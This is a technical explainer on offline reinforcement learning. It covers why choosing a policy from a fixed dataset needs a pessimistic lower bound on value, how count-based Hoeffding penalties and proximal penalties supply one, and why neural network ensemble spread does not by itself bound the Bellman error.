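# Uncertainty estimates from neural networks and whether they can bound the value of a policy

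## Policy values, fixed datasets and the need for an error bound

Uncertainty estimation in deep learning is a family of techniques for estimating how far off a neural network's prediction may be. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that deals with sequences of decisions, has a demanding use for these techniques. Someone who must choose how to treat patients or run a machine from past records alone would like to know how badly the chosen plan could turn out. This requires a lower bound on the plan's value, and calculating that bound requires a number at least as large as the error in the estimate of that value. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020) argued in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* that no technique then known for neural networks could supply such a number.

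### States, actions and values

The usual model is the Markov decision process. At each step, the environment is in some state and the decision-maker takes an action. The action brings a reward, here a number between 0 and 1, and the environment moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives, for each state, an action or a probability for each action. A reward t steps ahead has weight γ^t, where the discount factor γ is at least 0 and below 1. The policy value is the expected discounted sum of rewards from following the policy, and it cannot exceed 1/(1−γ). In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) call 1/(1−γ) the effective horizon because it reflects how many steps ahead rewards still matter.

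Take a machine that is either working or broken. Running a working machine earns 1, after which it breaks with probability 0.1. A broken machine earns 0 for ever. With γ = 0.9 and the policy of always running it, the value V of a working machine satisfies

V = 1 + 0.9 × (0.9 × V + 0.1 × 0),

which gives V = 1/0.19, or about 5.26. The right-hand side is the Bellman update, after the mathematician Richard Bellman: it replaces the value of a state-action (a state together with an action taken there) by the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state. One need not solve the equation directly. Starting from a guess of 0 and applying the update again and again gives 1, then 1.81, then 2.47, and the sequence settles at 5.26 whatever the first guess.

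The calculation uses the true breakdown probability, which a learner does not have. Suppose a log holds ten runs of the working machine and no breakdowns, which happens about 35% of the time. The breakdown rate in the log is zero, so the estimated update is 1 + 0.9 × V. At V = 5.26 this gives 5.74, while the true update gives 5.26. The gap of 0.47 is the Bellman error at this state-action pair. Each round of updating starts from the inflated result of the previous round, so the error accumulates and the estimate converges to V = 10, nearly twice the true value. The final overestimate of 4.74 is the one-step error multiplied by the effective horizon of 10. This is why a bound on policy value usually starts from a bound on the Bellman error.

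### Choosing from a fixed dataset

A learner with access to the machine would soon correct the mistake, since running it more would produce breakdowns. In offline reinforcement learning, the learner must instead choose a policy using a fixed dataset, with no further interaction with the environment. Jiang and Xie (2025) explain the reasons for this restriction in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*. In clinical trials, online education or recommendation systems, people are part of the environment. People are hard to simulate accurately, and a learner that tries out poor decisions early on can do real harm. Logs of normal operation, however, already exist.

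Such logs reflect the policy in use when they were recorded, and a better policy may lead to states and actions that rarely appear in them. Data coverage is how well a dataset represents the state-action pairs that a given policy visits. Where coverage is poor, value estimates are noisy, and the noise does the most harm when the estimates are used to choose a policy.

The obvious procedure is to estimate the value of every candidate policy and take the highest. Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest of many noisy estimates is likely to be one whose noise happened to point upwards. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. Buckman and colleagues state it as a bound. Write V(π) for the true value of policy π, V̂(π) for its estimate and V* for the best achievable value. The loss from choosing by the estimates is at most

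min over π of [ (V* − V(π)) + (V(π) − V̂(π)) ] + max over π of [ V̂(π) − V(π) ].

The minimum is small if there is at least one good policy whose value is not greatly underestimated. A few expert demonstrations in the dataset can be enough to ensure this. The maximum is the largest overestimate for any policy, so a single bad policy that happens to look good in the data can make it large. Underestimates are therefore mostly harmless compared with overestimates, but an ordinary prediction method treats both alike.

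Overestimation may even help when a learner can still collect data. Many online algorithms deliberately raise their estimates where data are scarce so that the learner collects more data there. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how the same optimism on a fixed dataset leads the policy to confidently take actions that have little support in the data, and so to fail on deployment.

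### One good action among a thousand

Buckman and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single state and 1,000 actions, each of which gives a reward of 0 or 1. The reward is 1 with probability 0.99 for the first action and 0.01 for each of the other 999. The dataset contains 10,000 pulls of the first action and one pull of each of the others.

A person looking at the records would easily choose the good action, but the rule "take the highest observed mean" almost never does. The good action has an observed mean of 1 only if all 10,000 of its pulls pay, which has a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. A bad action has an observed mean of 1 if its only pull pays, which has a probability of 0.01. There are 999 bad actions, so on average about ten have an observed mean of 1, and the probability that none does is about 4 × 10⁻⁵. The rule therefore almost always picks one of these and earns an average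 of 0.01 per pull instead of 0.99.

Chen and colleagues consider two actions with mean rewards of 1 and 0 and normally distributed noise. They prove that when the worse action has a single record, choosing the action with the higher observed mean loses at least 0.075 in reward on average, however many records the better action has.

The remedy is to rank actions by a lower bound on their mean. Hoeffding's inequality provides one. For n independent outcomes between 0 and 1, the observed mean lies further than w from the true mean with probability at most 2·exp(−2nw²). The bound has to hold for all 1,000 actions at once, because the choice goes to whichever action comes out on top, and one failure among the thousand could be the one that wins. So each action gets a thousandth of the total permitted failure probability δ. Setting 2·exp(−2nw²) equal to δ/1,000 and solving for w gives

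w = √( ln(2,000/δ) / (2n) ).

With δ = 0.05, this is about 2.30/√n. The good action's observed mean will be very close to 0.99, and the comparison is as follows.

| Action | Pulls | Observed mean | Margin w | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The good action | 10,000 | 0.99 | 0.023 | 0.967 |
| A bad action whose pull paid (about 10) | 1 | 1 | 2.30 | −1.30, so 0 |
| A bad action whose pull did not pay (about 989) | 1 | 0 | 2.30 | −2.30, so 0 |

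Rewards cannot be negative, so a lower bound below zero is uninformative and can be replaced with 0. The good action has the highest lower bound by a wide margin. An action that returned a reward of 1 on every pull would need six pulls before its lower bound rose above zero, and nearly 5,000 before it exceeded the good action's lower bound.

Pessimism means ranking policies by a lower estimate of their value, obtained by subtracting a penalty for uncertainty. Its drawback is that it would have passed over one of the 999 actions even if that action had in fact given a reward every time. But the possible loss is now limited, as Jiang and Xie show in two lines. If every lower bound is valid, the chosen action is worth at least its own lower bound, which is at least as high as the best action's lower bound because the chosen action has the highest one. The loss is therefore at most the gap between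 the best action's true mean and its lower bound. Here that gap is at most twice that action's margin, or about 0.046. The huge margins on the other 999 actions do not affect this limit.

Buckman and colleagues acknowledge that the example may look contrived, but argue that choosing among actions in one state resembles choosing among policies in many states, and that there are far more than a thousand policies. With two actions in each of 20 states, there are over a million deterministic policies, and a log from a handful of similar experts covers few of them. They add that in most real tasks bad policies vastly outnumber good ones, so an overestimated policy is probably bad. This is a plausibility argument, and their own experiments show where it stops applying. On four simplified Atari games, choosing by plain estimates worked well when the data came from random play, which tries everything,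 but poorly when it came from a near-optimal player.

### Ignorance and chance

The margin w reflects one kind of uncertainty and leaves out another. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) gives the standard account of the two. Aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the outcome itself, as with a coin about to be flipped. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge. In the paper's example, someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail as they are about the coin, but they can find the answer in a dictionary.

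In the thousand-action problem, aleatoric uncertainty is identical for all 1,000 actions, because a payoff that arrives 99 times in 100 has the same variance, 0.0099, as one that arrives once in 100. A penalty proportional to it would lower every estimate equally and leave the lucky ten ranked highest. The good action's uncertainty differs only in the epistemic part, which 10,000 pulls have almost removed. A penalty for offline use therefore has to depend on epistemic uncertainty. Outcome noise still matters indirectly, because more noise takes more data to average out.

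More data does not always reduce epistemic uncertainty, so the definition textbooks often give, the part of uncertainty that more data would reduce, is too loose for fixed datasets. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves this with a small construction. A hidden coin flip determines the label at one input, and every training example comes from a second input whose labels are independent of the flip. The uncertainty about the first input is wholly epistemic, but it stays at its maximum however many of these examples arrive, while a single observation at the first input removes it. Similarly, another year of logs from the same policy does not reduce the uncertainty about an action that the policy never takes.

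The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty also depends on the model. The machine's breakdowns may appear random in a model whose data record only "working" or "broken", but become partly predictable once the data include the temperature of the bearings. Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, therefore treat the split as a modelling convention rather than a property of the data. A penalty based only on the part of a network's output labelled epistemic depends on that convention.

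### What the techniques for networks give, and the claim of 2020

Hoeffding's inequality requires a count of independent outcomes for each state-action. These outcomes can be counted in a small table of states, but a network that takes camera images as input may never receive the same state twice. Even with a count, the network's error at a state-action would not depend simply on that count, because training on one record also changes the network's predictions at many other states, for better or worse.

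Gillis and Trappenberg separate uncertainty estimation in deep learning into two steps. A method first produces a set of predictions or a probability distribution, and a measure then condenses it into a number. The estimate may be a spread, such as the standard deviation of several networks' predictions at one input, or a whole distribution over possible outcomes. Some methods skip the set of predictions and return a score directly, such as the distance between a new input and the training data. Any of these can be larger on unfamiliar inputs, which is roughly what the word "uncertainty" suggests. But a spread of 0.02 among five networks measures only how much those networks disagree. Turning it into a bound requires a further argument that the true value lies within a stated multiple of 0.02, with a stated probability. Hoeffding's inequality, by contrast, already provides a bound with a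 stated probability.

Buckman and colleagues were addressing this missing step when they wrote that the techniques in the neural network literature "capture something analogous to an intuitive notion of uncertainty", but "none are principled enough to be useful in computing Bellman uncertainty". Bellman uncertainty, which others call an uncertainty quantifier, is a function that, with a stated probability, is at least as large as the Bellman error at every state-action pair at once. They thought the only such function anyone could implement for a network was the trivial one, equal to 1/(1−γ) everywhere. This function is valid because no value can be further off than that. But it is the same for an action with 10,000 records as for an action with one, so it can't be used to distinguish a sound estimate from a lucky one.

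The claim is that the techniques come with no guarantee, even if they work well in practice. It dates from 2020, and the timeline of methods in Gillis and Trappenberg has more than a dozen entries from 2021 or later. The older techniques also rest on quite different ideas, so the claim has to be tested separately for each method.

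## Stating what the error bound must satisfy

Whether a technique for neural networks yields an uncertainty quantifier depends on the definition of the term. Two papers from 2020 define it differently, and the difference matters most when a network makes the estimates.

### Two definitions

Let V be any function that assigns a value to each state. Its true Bellman update, (BV)(s,a), is the expected reward for taking action a in state s plus γ times the average of V over the next states. B̂V is the estimate of BV from the dataset. When the states fit in a small table, B̂ uses the average recorded reward and the recorded frequencies of next states.

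Buckman and colleagues define a Bellman uncertainty function u as one that satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

u(s,a) ≥ | (B̂V)(s,a) − (BV)(s,a) | for every state-action and every V.

Here V ranges over all functions with values between 0 and 1/(1−γ), whether or not they are the values of any policy.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, ask for less. Their uncertainty quantifier satisfies, with probability at least 1 − δ,

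u(s,a) ≥ | (B̂V̂)(s,a) − (BV̂)(s,a) | for every state-action,

where V̂ is the single value function that the algorithm has computed from the same dataset. They state the definition for tasks with a fixed number of steps. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the discounted version shown here. This definition also leaves the method of estimation open. B̂V̂ can be an average, a linear regression or the output of a network, so the definition still makes sense where no table of averages exists.

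In both definitions, the probability is over the random collection of the dataset, and one violation anywhere counts as a failure. With δ = 0.05, the inequality would hold everywhere for at least 19 in 20 datasets collected in the same way. A separate 95% interval for each state-action is a much weaker guarantee, because among 256 state-actions, about 13 intervals could fail in a typical dataset.

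The two papers make different assumptions about how the data are collected. Buckman and colleagues treat each recorded state-action pair as an independent draw from a fixed distribution. They acknowledge this is a simplification, since real logs usually contain sequences of steps from a policy that changes over time. Jin and colleagues require only that each reward and next state depend on the past through the current state and action alone, so whoever collects the data may choose actions in any way, including in response to earlier outcomes.

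Together the definitions give a checklist for any proposed penalty:

1. It is an upper bound on the Bellman error, in the same units as value. A score that merely tends to rise with the error does not qualify.
2. It holds with a stated probability, which follows from stated assumptions about the data.
3. It holds at every state-action at once, including those with no records.
4. It holds for a value function fitted to the same data.
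5. It is small enough to be useful, which means well below 1/(1−γ) wherever the data are informative.

The trivial bound of 1/(1−γ) passes the first four tests and fails the fifth.

### From one-step errors to an error in value

A bound on the Bellman error is only a means to a bound on policy value. To get from one to the other, fix a policy, and let B and B̂ also average over the actions that this policy takes. Its true value V satisfies V = BV, and the plain estimate V̂, before any penalty, satisfies V̂ = B̂V̂. Therefore

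V̂ − V = B̂V̂ − BV = (B̂V̂ − B̂V) + (B̂V − BV).

The last bracket is the Bellman error at the true value function. In the other bracket the rewards cancel, which leaves γ times the average of V̂ − V at the next state. So the error at a state equals the Bellman error there plus γ times the average error one step later. Substituting this relation into itself again and again gives

V̂(s) − V(s) = the sum over t = 0, 1, 2, … of γ^t × (the expected Bellman error t steps after s).

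This sum weights each state-action in proportion to its discounted visits, the expected number of times the policy goes there, with a visit t steps ahead counted as γ^t. Discounted visits add up to 1/(1−γ) over all state-actions. Replacing every Bellman error with u turns the sum into an upper limit on the error in value. Buckman and colleagues call this limit the value uncertainty of the policy.

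The expectation in this sum uses the estimated transitions, so anyone with the dataset and a valid u can compute the limit. The same difference also splits as (B̂V̂ − BV̂) + (BV̂ − BV), which gives a sum over visits in the true environment, with Bellman errors evaluated at the fitted function V̂.

Both versions give the same overestimate, 4.74, for the machine whose log contains no breakdowns. One multiplies the Bellman error at the true value, 0.474, by 10, the number of discounted visits to the working state in a model where the machine never breaks. The other uses the Bellman error at the fitted value of 10, which is 0.9 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.9, and multiplies it by the number of discounted visits on the real machine, which is only 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26 because that machine does break.

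Weighting by visits gives a much tighter bound than multiplying the worst Bellman error by the effective horizon. Suppose γ = 0.9, and a policy makes 9.9 of its 10 discounted visits where u is 0.1 and the other 0.1 where there is no data and u is 10. The weighted sum is 0.99 + 1, or about 2. The worst-case product is 100, even though no value can exceed 10. A policy can therefore have a useful bound even if the dataset lacks some state-actions, as long as it rarely visits them.

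A bound on a policy's value can fail if it assumes that uncertainty grows only slowly from one step to the next. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping*, assumed that the average uncertainty at the next step is at most κ times the current uncertainty, for some κ below 1/γ, where γ is the discount factor. From this they derived a limit on how far a new policy could fall below the one that collected the data. Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations*, showed that the assumption fails in a simple case. If a state with N records leads to n states with equal probability, each of them has only about N/n records. An uncertainty proportional to one over the square root of the count is then √n times larger at the next step. With γ = 0.9, two successor states are enough to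 break the assumption, because √2 exceeds 1/0.9. On randomly generated problems, Scholl and colleagues found no case in which the assumption held at any discount factor above 0.6. Before they published these results, two other papers had repeated the claim that the 2019 method was provably safe.

### What pessimism guarantees

The limit on the loss from choosing a policy by its estimated value, with its minimum for underestimates and its maximum for overestimates, is a special case of a result about any objective f and any substitute, or proxy, f̂. Let x* be the best option under f and x̂ the best under f̂. For every option x,

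f(x*) − f(x̂) = [f(x*) − f̂(x)] + [f̂(x) − f̂(x̂)] + [f̂(x̂) − f(x̂)].

The middle bracket cannot be positive, because x̂ has the highest proxy score. The last bracket is at most the largest overestimate of any option. These bounds hold for any x, so choosing the x that makes the first bracket smallest gives the theorem. Buckman and colleagues show that no smaller limit holds in general. An example with two options is enough. Their true scores are 0 and 1, and both have a proxy score of 1. If the tie goes to the worse option, the loss is 1, which is the most the theorem allows.

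Pessimism changes the proxy. Let μ(π) be the value uncertainty of policy π from the starting state, and rank policies by their plain estimate minus αμ(π), where α lies between 0 and 1. The plain estimate is within μ(π) of the truth, so the penalised one is at most (1−α)μ(π) too high and at most (1+α)μ(π) too low. Inserting these limits in the theorem gives

loss ≤ min over π of [ (V* − V(π)) + (1+α)μ(π) ] + (1−α) × max over π of μ(π).

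Suppose the best policy has a value uncertainty of 0.5 and the least-covered policy has 8. The loss is at most 8.5 without a penalty, 4.75 with α = 0.5, and 1 with α = 1. At α = 1 the bound no longer depends on the largest uncertainty, so the guarantee requires only one good policy with good coverage.

The bound never gets worse as α rises to 1, because raising α increases the first term in proportion to the uncertainty of one policy and reduces the second in proportion to the largest uncertainty of any policy. The bound therefore does not support Buckman and colleagues' remark that the best α generally lies between the extremes. A smaller α may still give a higher return in practice, since u covers the worst case and typical errors are much smaller.

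Jin and colleagues reach a similar guarantee by subtracting the penalty in every update. Their algorithm, pessimistic value iteration, sets Q̂ = B̂V̂ − u, takes the action with the highest Q̂ in each state and uses that highest value as the new V̂. If u is valid, the gap BV̂ − Q̂ lies between 0 and 2u at every state-action. The gap is 0 where B̂V̂ overestimates BV̂ by u, and 2u where it underestimates BV̂ by u. Summing these gaps along two different paths yields two results.

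Along the path of the chosen policy, the sum of discounted gaps equals the policy's true value minus V̂. No gap is negative, so V̂ is a lower bound on the value of the chosen policy. Along the path of an optimal policy, the sum is at least V* − V̂, and each gap is at most 2u. In the discounted form of Hu and colleagues, therefore,

loss ≤ 2 × the expected sum of γ^t u(s_t, a_t) along the path of an optimal policy.

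If γ is 0.9 and an optimal policy visits only state-actions where u is 0.1, the loss is at most 2 × 10 × 0.1 = 2, however large the penalties are elsewhere.

Someone with the dataset and a valid u can calculate V̂ and report it as a lower bound. The limit on the loss depends on where an optimal policy would go in the true environment, which nobody knows, so it can't be calculated for a particular dataset. It is useful for understanding what kind of data make pessimism work.

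The optimizer's curse arises in this analysis because the chosen policy and the errors depend on the same data, which Jin and colleagues call spurious correlation. A valid penalty removes the effect of this correlation by making every gap non-negative, whichever policy the algorithm picks.

### The size of a count-based penalty

For a table of states, Buckman and colleagues construct u from Hoeffding's inequality. Fix a value function V. Each record at a state-action supplies one outcome, the reward plus γ times V at the next state, and this lies between 0 and 1/(1−γ). The estimated update is the average of these outcomes. Dividing the permitted failure probability δ equally among all K state-actions gives, for a state-action with n records,

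u(s,a) = 1/(1−γ) × the smaller of √( ln(2K/δ) / (2n) ) and 1.

The algorithms were tested on an 8 by 8 grid with four moves, so K = 256. With γ = 0.9 and δ = 0.05, the logarithm is ln(10,240) = 9.23, and the penalty is 21.5/√n, capped at 10.

| Records at each state-action | Penalty u | Resulting limit on the error in value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 (the formula gives 21.5) | 10 |
| 5 | 9.6 | 10 |
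| 462 | 1.0 | just under 10 |
| 10,000 | 0.21 | 2.1 |
| 46,000 | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| 4.6 million | 0.01 | 0.1 |

The penalty is smaller than the trivial bound once a state-action has five records. The bound on the policy's value needs far more data because it adds together as many as ten penalties. It improves on the trivial range of 0 to 10 only once each state-action has 462 records. Reducing the penalty to 0.1 takes about 46,000 records per state-action, or nearly 12 million in total.

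The number of records needed for a given u grows with the square of the effective horizon, and the number needed for a given error in value grows with its fourth power. The grid experiments used γ = 0.99, for which the penalty is 215/√n and the trivial bound on the value error is 100. The largest dataset had 200,000 records. Spread evenly, these would give 781 records per state-action and a penalty of 7.7, which is still too large to improve on the trivial bound.

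The penalty in the experiments was much smaller. Buckman and colleagues folded all constants into α and set the result to 1 after a manual search. This leaves a penalty of about 1/√n, roughly 1/215 of what Hoeffding's inequality requires at δ = 0.05. The pessimistic algorithm's good results on the grid are therefore evidence for a penalty that shrinks with the square root of the count, but they do not show that a penalty with a guarantee performs well.

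Part of the excess arises because Hoeffding's inequality allows for the most variable outcomes possible. Scholl and colleagues consider a bound by Maurer and Pontil that uses the observed variance instead. Its margin has one term proportional to the standard deviation divided by √n, and another that does not depend on the variance and shrinks roughly as 1/n. For the same 256 state-actions with outcomes that never vary, the margin is about 232/(n−1), so a penalty of 0.1 requires about 2,300 records instead of 46,000. Below about 120 records, however, Hoeffding's inequality gives the smaller penalty even in this ideal case. Scholl and colleagues found that using the variance-based bound in their own algorithms did not significantly improve performance.

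### A value function chosen after seeing the data

The derivation above had to fix V first, because Hoeffding's inequality applies only if the records did not influence V. Buckman and colleagues' definition requires the bound to hold for every V at once, but their count-based formula does not guarantee this.

The formula can fail when V is chosen after looking at the data. Suppose an action leads to each of 64 states with equal probability, and the dataset contains 20 records of it. With γ = 0.9, the penalty is 21.5/√20 = 4.8. Let V be 10 for every next state that appears in those records and 0 for the others. The estimated update is then the reward plus 9. But at most 20 of the 64 states have a value of 10, so the true update is at most the reward plus 2.8. The Bellman error is therefore at least 6.2, well above the penalty. A real algorithm would not choose such an extreme V, but its choice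 is biased in the same direction because it builds its policy around the states that looked good in the data.

A bound can cover every V, but this requires a larger penalty. For a given state-action, the Bellman error is largest when V takes only the extreme values 0 and 1/(1−γ). With S states there are 2^S such functions, and applying Hoeffding's inequality to each adds S × ln 2 to the logarithm. Nadjahi and colleagues use an error function with this 2^S inside the logarithm to bound the whole distribution of next states. On the 64-state grid, the logarithm rises from 9.2 to 53.6 and the penalty from 21.5/√n to 51.8/√n. The penalty then falls below the trivial bound at 27 records and reaches 0.1 at about 268,000. With 10,000 states and four actions, the penalty would be 22 times larger than the one for a fixed V. Buckman and colleagues give this increase, of order √S, as their reason for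 not bounding the transition probabilities separately. They suggest that a further type of interval, based on how many next states remain unseen, could reduce it when transitions are nearly deterministic.

The cost is visible in guarantees for complete algorithms. One method that Scholl and colleagues review keeps the action probabilities of the data-collecting policy at every state-action with at most N records, and optimises freely elsewhere. With high probability, the new policy's value falls short of the old one's by at most

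(4·Vmax/(1−γ)) × √( (2/N) × ln(2K·2^S/δ) ),

where Vmax is the largest possible value. On the grid with γ = 0.9, this limit is below the trivial 10 only if N exceeds about 171,000. The thresholds that performed best in their two benchmark problems were 10 and 7.

Someone evaluating a single policy, fixed before looking at the data, can use the smaller penalty because that policy's true value function does not depend on the records. Summing the penalty over estimated visits then bounds the error. This sum is essential, but Nadjahi and colleagues bounded the value error at a state-action by a multiple of 1/√n using only the count at that state-action. Scholl and colleagues objected that Hoeffding's inequality applies to averages of independent outcomes, and that a value computed through an estimated model is not such an average. Its error also includes the errors at every later step, where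 there may be far fewer records. They replaced this value with the average of the total discounted rewards observed after each visit, which is an average of independent outcomes if the sequences are independent.

The problem returns when we choose among policies. *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) bounds the largest evaluation error over all policies by two terms, the second of which has a factor of √S. *Optimal Uniform OPE and Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) distinguishes evaluating all policies from the narrower task of evaluating only those close to the policy that looks best in the estimated model.

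Jin and colleagues' definition is narrower still, since it concerns only the fitted V̂, and this allows simpler proofs. The simplest approach is to split the data, computing V̂ from one part and the estimated update from another. V̂ can then be treated as fixed when analysing the second part, but each computation has fewer records. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a proof that does not split the data. For each state, it constructs an auxiliary problem whose value function does not depend on the records at that state. A concentration inequality applies to this function, and because the function is close to V̂, the result carries over with a small correction. This gives a valid count-based penalty that accounts for variance.

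### Counts, networks and the trivial bound

Every count-based penalty requires the estimate at a state-action to be an average of that state-action's own records. A network's output is not such an average, so the penalty can be too small or too large. A state-action with 46,000 records may have a large error because the network has smoothed over a real difference between it and its neighbours. Another with no records may have a small error because its neighbours behave the same way. Buckman and colleagues therefore consider counts meaningless for networks and concentration inequalities inapplicable. They add that, once estimates generalise, the least uncertain policy may not be the one with the most records.

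A quantity other than the count would have to measure how much information the data contain about each state-action pair. Jin and colleagues prove that such a quantity exists for problems that are linear in known features, but their proof relies on that linearity. For neural networks, Buckman and colleagues had only the trivial bound of 1/(1−γ).

This bound alone cannot separate one policy from another, but Buckman and colleagues obtained a usable penalty from it by comparing each policy π with b, the policy that the action frequencies in the dataset suggest. Suppose that in some state π moves a share p of its probability to actions that b takes less often. Each unit of moved probability can add at most 1/(1−γ) to the uncertainty at that step and γ/(1−γ)² to the uncertainty of everything afterwards. These add up to 1/(1−γ)². Summing over the states that π visits gives

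μ(π) ≤ μ(b) + the expected discounted sum of p(s)/(1−γ)² along the path of π.

Here p(s) is the total variation distance between the two policies in state s, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their action probabilities. Since μ(b) is the same for every π, we can ignore it when ranking policies. The result is a penalty for departing from the data-collecting policy. Buckman and colleagues call algorithms that use this penalty "proximal".

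The penalty depends on π because the derivation adds to it for each action that π takes more often than b does, but subtracts nothing for the actions that π takes less often. If the uncertainty u were 1/(1−γ) everywhere, subtracting for those actions too would cancel the penalty. The penalty is thus a cautious guess about u, which is unknown but likely to be smaller on the actions in the data.

Omitting the term μ(b) is a serious problem for anyone who needs a lower bound on policy value. With γ = 0.9, the trivial bound on μ(b) is 100, ten times the highest possible policy value. The proximal penalty can rank policies, but the penalised estimate is not a lower bound until someone bounds the error for the data-collecting policy by other means.

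The penalty is also very large. With γ = 0.9 it is 100 × p(s), so moving a tenth of the probability in one state incurs a penalty of 10, which equals the full range of values. Buckman and colleagues note that for any α of at least 1−γ, here 0.1, the best penalised policy is b, because moving a share p of probability incurs a penalty of at least p/(1−γ) and cannot gain more than that. The version with the full guarantee, at α = 1, therefore only imitates the data. In their experiments with simplified Atari games, they again absorbed the constants and used a total coefficient of 0.25, which lets the policy depart from b but is too small to guarantee against overestimation.

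Unlike a count-based penalty, a proximal algorithm's penalty for departing from b does not shrink as the dataset grows. The algorithm may therefore never find the optimal policy, even when the dataset determines the environment completely.

Even so, Buckman and colleagues found that many deep offline algorithms published in 2019 and 2020 resembled the proximal kind. These algorithms differed mainly in how they measured or limited the distance from the data-collecting policy. Two others from 2020 learned a model of the environment and subtracted a penalty that varied with the state-action pair, as a method based on a real uncertainty quantifier would. They computed this penalty from ensembles, a technique that Buckman and colleagues considered poorly motivated in theory.

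## Estimating uncertainty with ensembles

An ensemble is a set of networks with the same architecture, trained separately on the same task from different random starting weights. The trained networks are different functions even when they all fit the data. The mean of their predictions at each input serves as the estimate, and the standard deviation, called the ensemble spread, serves as the measure of uncertainty. The reasoning is that training on the same data moves every network towards the same values, so the predictions should be close together where there are many records and further apart where there are few.

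Gillis and Trappenberg call such "deep ensembles" the gold standard among uncertainty methods for neural networks. They base this on how well a method detects inputs unlike its training data and how closely its confidence matches its accuracy. A method can score well on both and still have a spread far smaller than its error at particular inputs.

### Where the spread comes from

Every deep ensemble gets some of its spread from the starting weights. An untrained network computes a random function of its input. Training corrects this function at the recorded inputs and partly corrects it at similar ones, but leaves much of it in place elsewhere. Far from the data, the spread comes mostly from these initial random functions.

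Resampling, or bootstrapping, adds variation that depends on the recorded outcomes. Each network gets its own dataset of the original size, drawn from the records with replacement, and any given record is missing from about 37% of these datasets. In the thousand-action problem, suppose each network predicts an action's average reward in its own resampled data, or 0 if the action is missing. For a bad action that was pulled once and returned a reward of 1, 63% of the networks predict 1 and the rest predict 0, so the mean is 0.63 and the spread 0.48. The good action has a mean of 0.99 and a spread of 0.001, so it ranks far higher. But this result depends on the prediction for missing actions. If that prediction were 1 instead of 0, those bad actions would have a mean of 1 and no spread.

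Resampling also cannot produce an event that is not in the log. If a machine ran ten times without a breakdown, every resampled dataset has a breakdown rate of zero. The estimated Bellman update at the true value function is then the same in all of them, so the spread is 0 even though the error is 0.47. Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, also note that resampling almost always helps ensembles of small models but can harm ensembles of deep networks.

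Random prior functions are a third source of spread. Each member of the ensemble is the sum of a trainable network and a second network with fixed random weights. Training fits the sum to the data, so the trainable network learns to cancel the fixed one at the recorded inputs. Nothing forces it to do so elsewhere, so the fixed networks keep the members different there. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Pessimistic Bootstrapping for Uncertainty-Driven Offline Reinforcement Learning*, found that adding such priors slightly improved their algorithm and made its results vary less between training runs. The designer chooses the scale of the fixed networks, which determines much of the spread far from the data.

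### A formula for very wide networks

In the limit of infinite width, an exact formula gives the spread in predictions caused by random starting weights. A network trained by gradient descent in this limit behaves as regression with a fixed kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two inputs. The formula for the spread uses two kernels. The neural tangent kernel Θ measures how much a training step at one input changes the prediction at another. The kernel K is the covariance between an untrained network's outputs at two inputs, taken over random starting weights.

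Let X be the recorded inputs, Y their target values and f₀ the network's function before training. Training to convergence with squared error gives

f(x) = w(x)·Y + [ f₀(x) − w(x)·f₀(X) ], with w(x) = Θ(x,X) Θ(X,X)⁻¹.

Here w(x) is a list of weights, one per record, for how much each record's target counts in the prediction at x. The weights depend on the inputs and the architecture alone. The bracket is what remains of the initial function after training. Initial functions average to zero, so Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent*, obtain a normal distribution for the trained predictions with

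mean(x) = w(x)·Y,

cov(x,x′) = K(x,x′) + w(x) K(X,X) w(x′)ᵀ − w(x) K(X,x′) − K(x,X) w(x′)ᵀ.

The spread at x is the square root of cov(x,x). The targets Y affect the mean but not the covariance, because they add the same amount, w(x)·Y, to every network's prediction.

Suppose there is only one record, and both kernels equal 1 between an input and itself and 0.8 between the recorded input and a new input x. Then w(x) = 0.8, and the variance at x is 1 + 0.64 − 1.28 = 0.36, so the spread is 0.6. If the function that the network is trying to learn were 100 times larger, the spread would still be 0.6, because the variance depends only on the kernels.

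| | Original function | Function times 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded target | 1 | 100 |
| True value at x | 0.5 | 50 |
| Ensemble mean at x | 0.8 | 80 |
| Error of the mean | 0.3 | 30 |
| Ensemble spread | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The spread is twice the error in the first case and a fiftieth of it in the second. Recording rewards in cents instead of dollars would cause this change. Multiplying the spread by a constant fixed in advance does not solve the problem, because a larger rescaling would make that constant too small.

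Many practitioners normalise the rewards to a standard range, which fixes the units but does not determine the shape of the function. The single record is compatible with a true value at x of either 0.8 or 0, and the ensemble has the same mean and spread in both cases. Ruling out 0 requires assuming a limit on how sharply the function can change between similar inputs. Kernel methods express this limit as a bound on the kernel norm, and the proofs that turn a spread into an error bound rely on it.

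The formula also implies that the spread is zero at every recorded input, whether the input has one record or 10,000, because w(x) gives all the weight to that input's own target and the bracket is therefore zero. Without resampling, an ensemble trained to convergence on the thousand-action data would predict a reward of exactly 1 for each of the lucky actions, with no spread. Stopping training early or penalising large weights leaves some spread at the recorded inputs, but the amount depends on these settings as well as on the noise.

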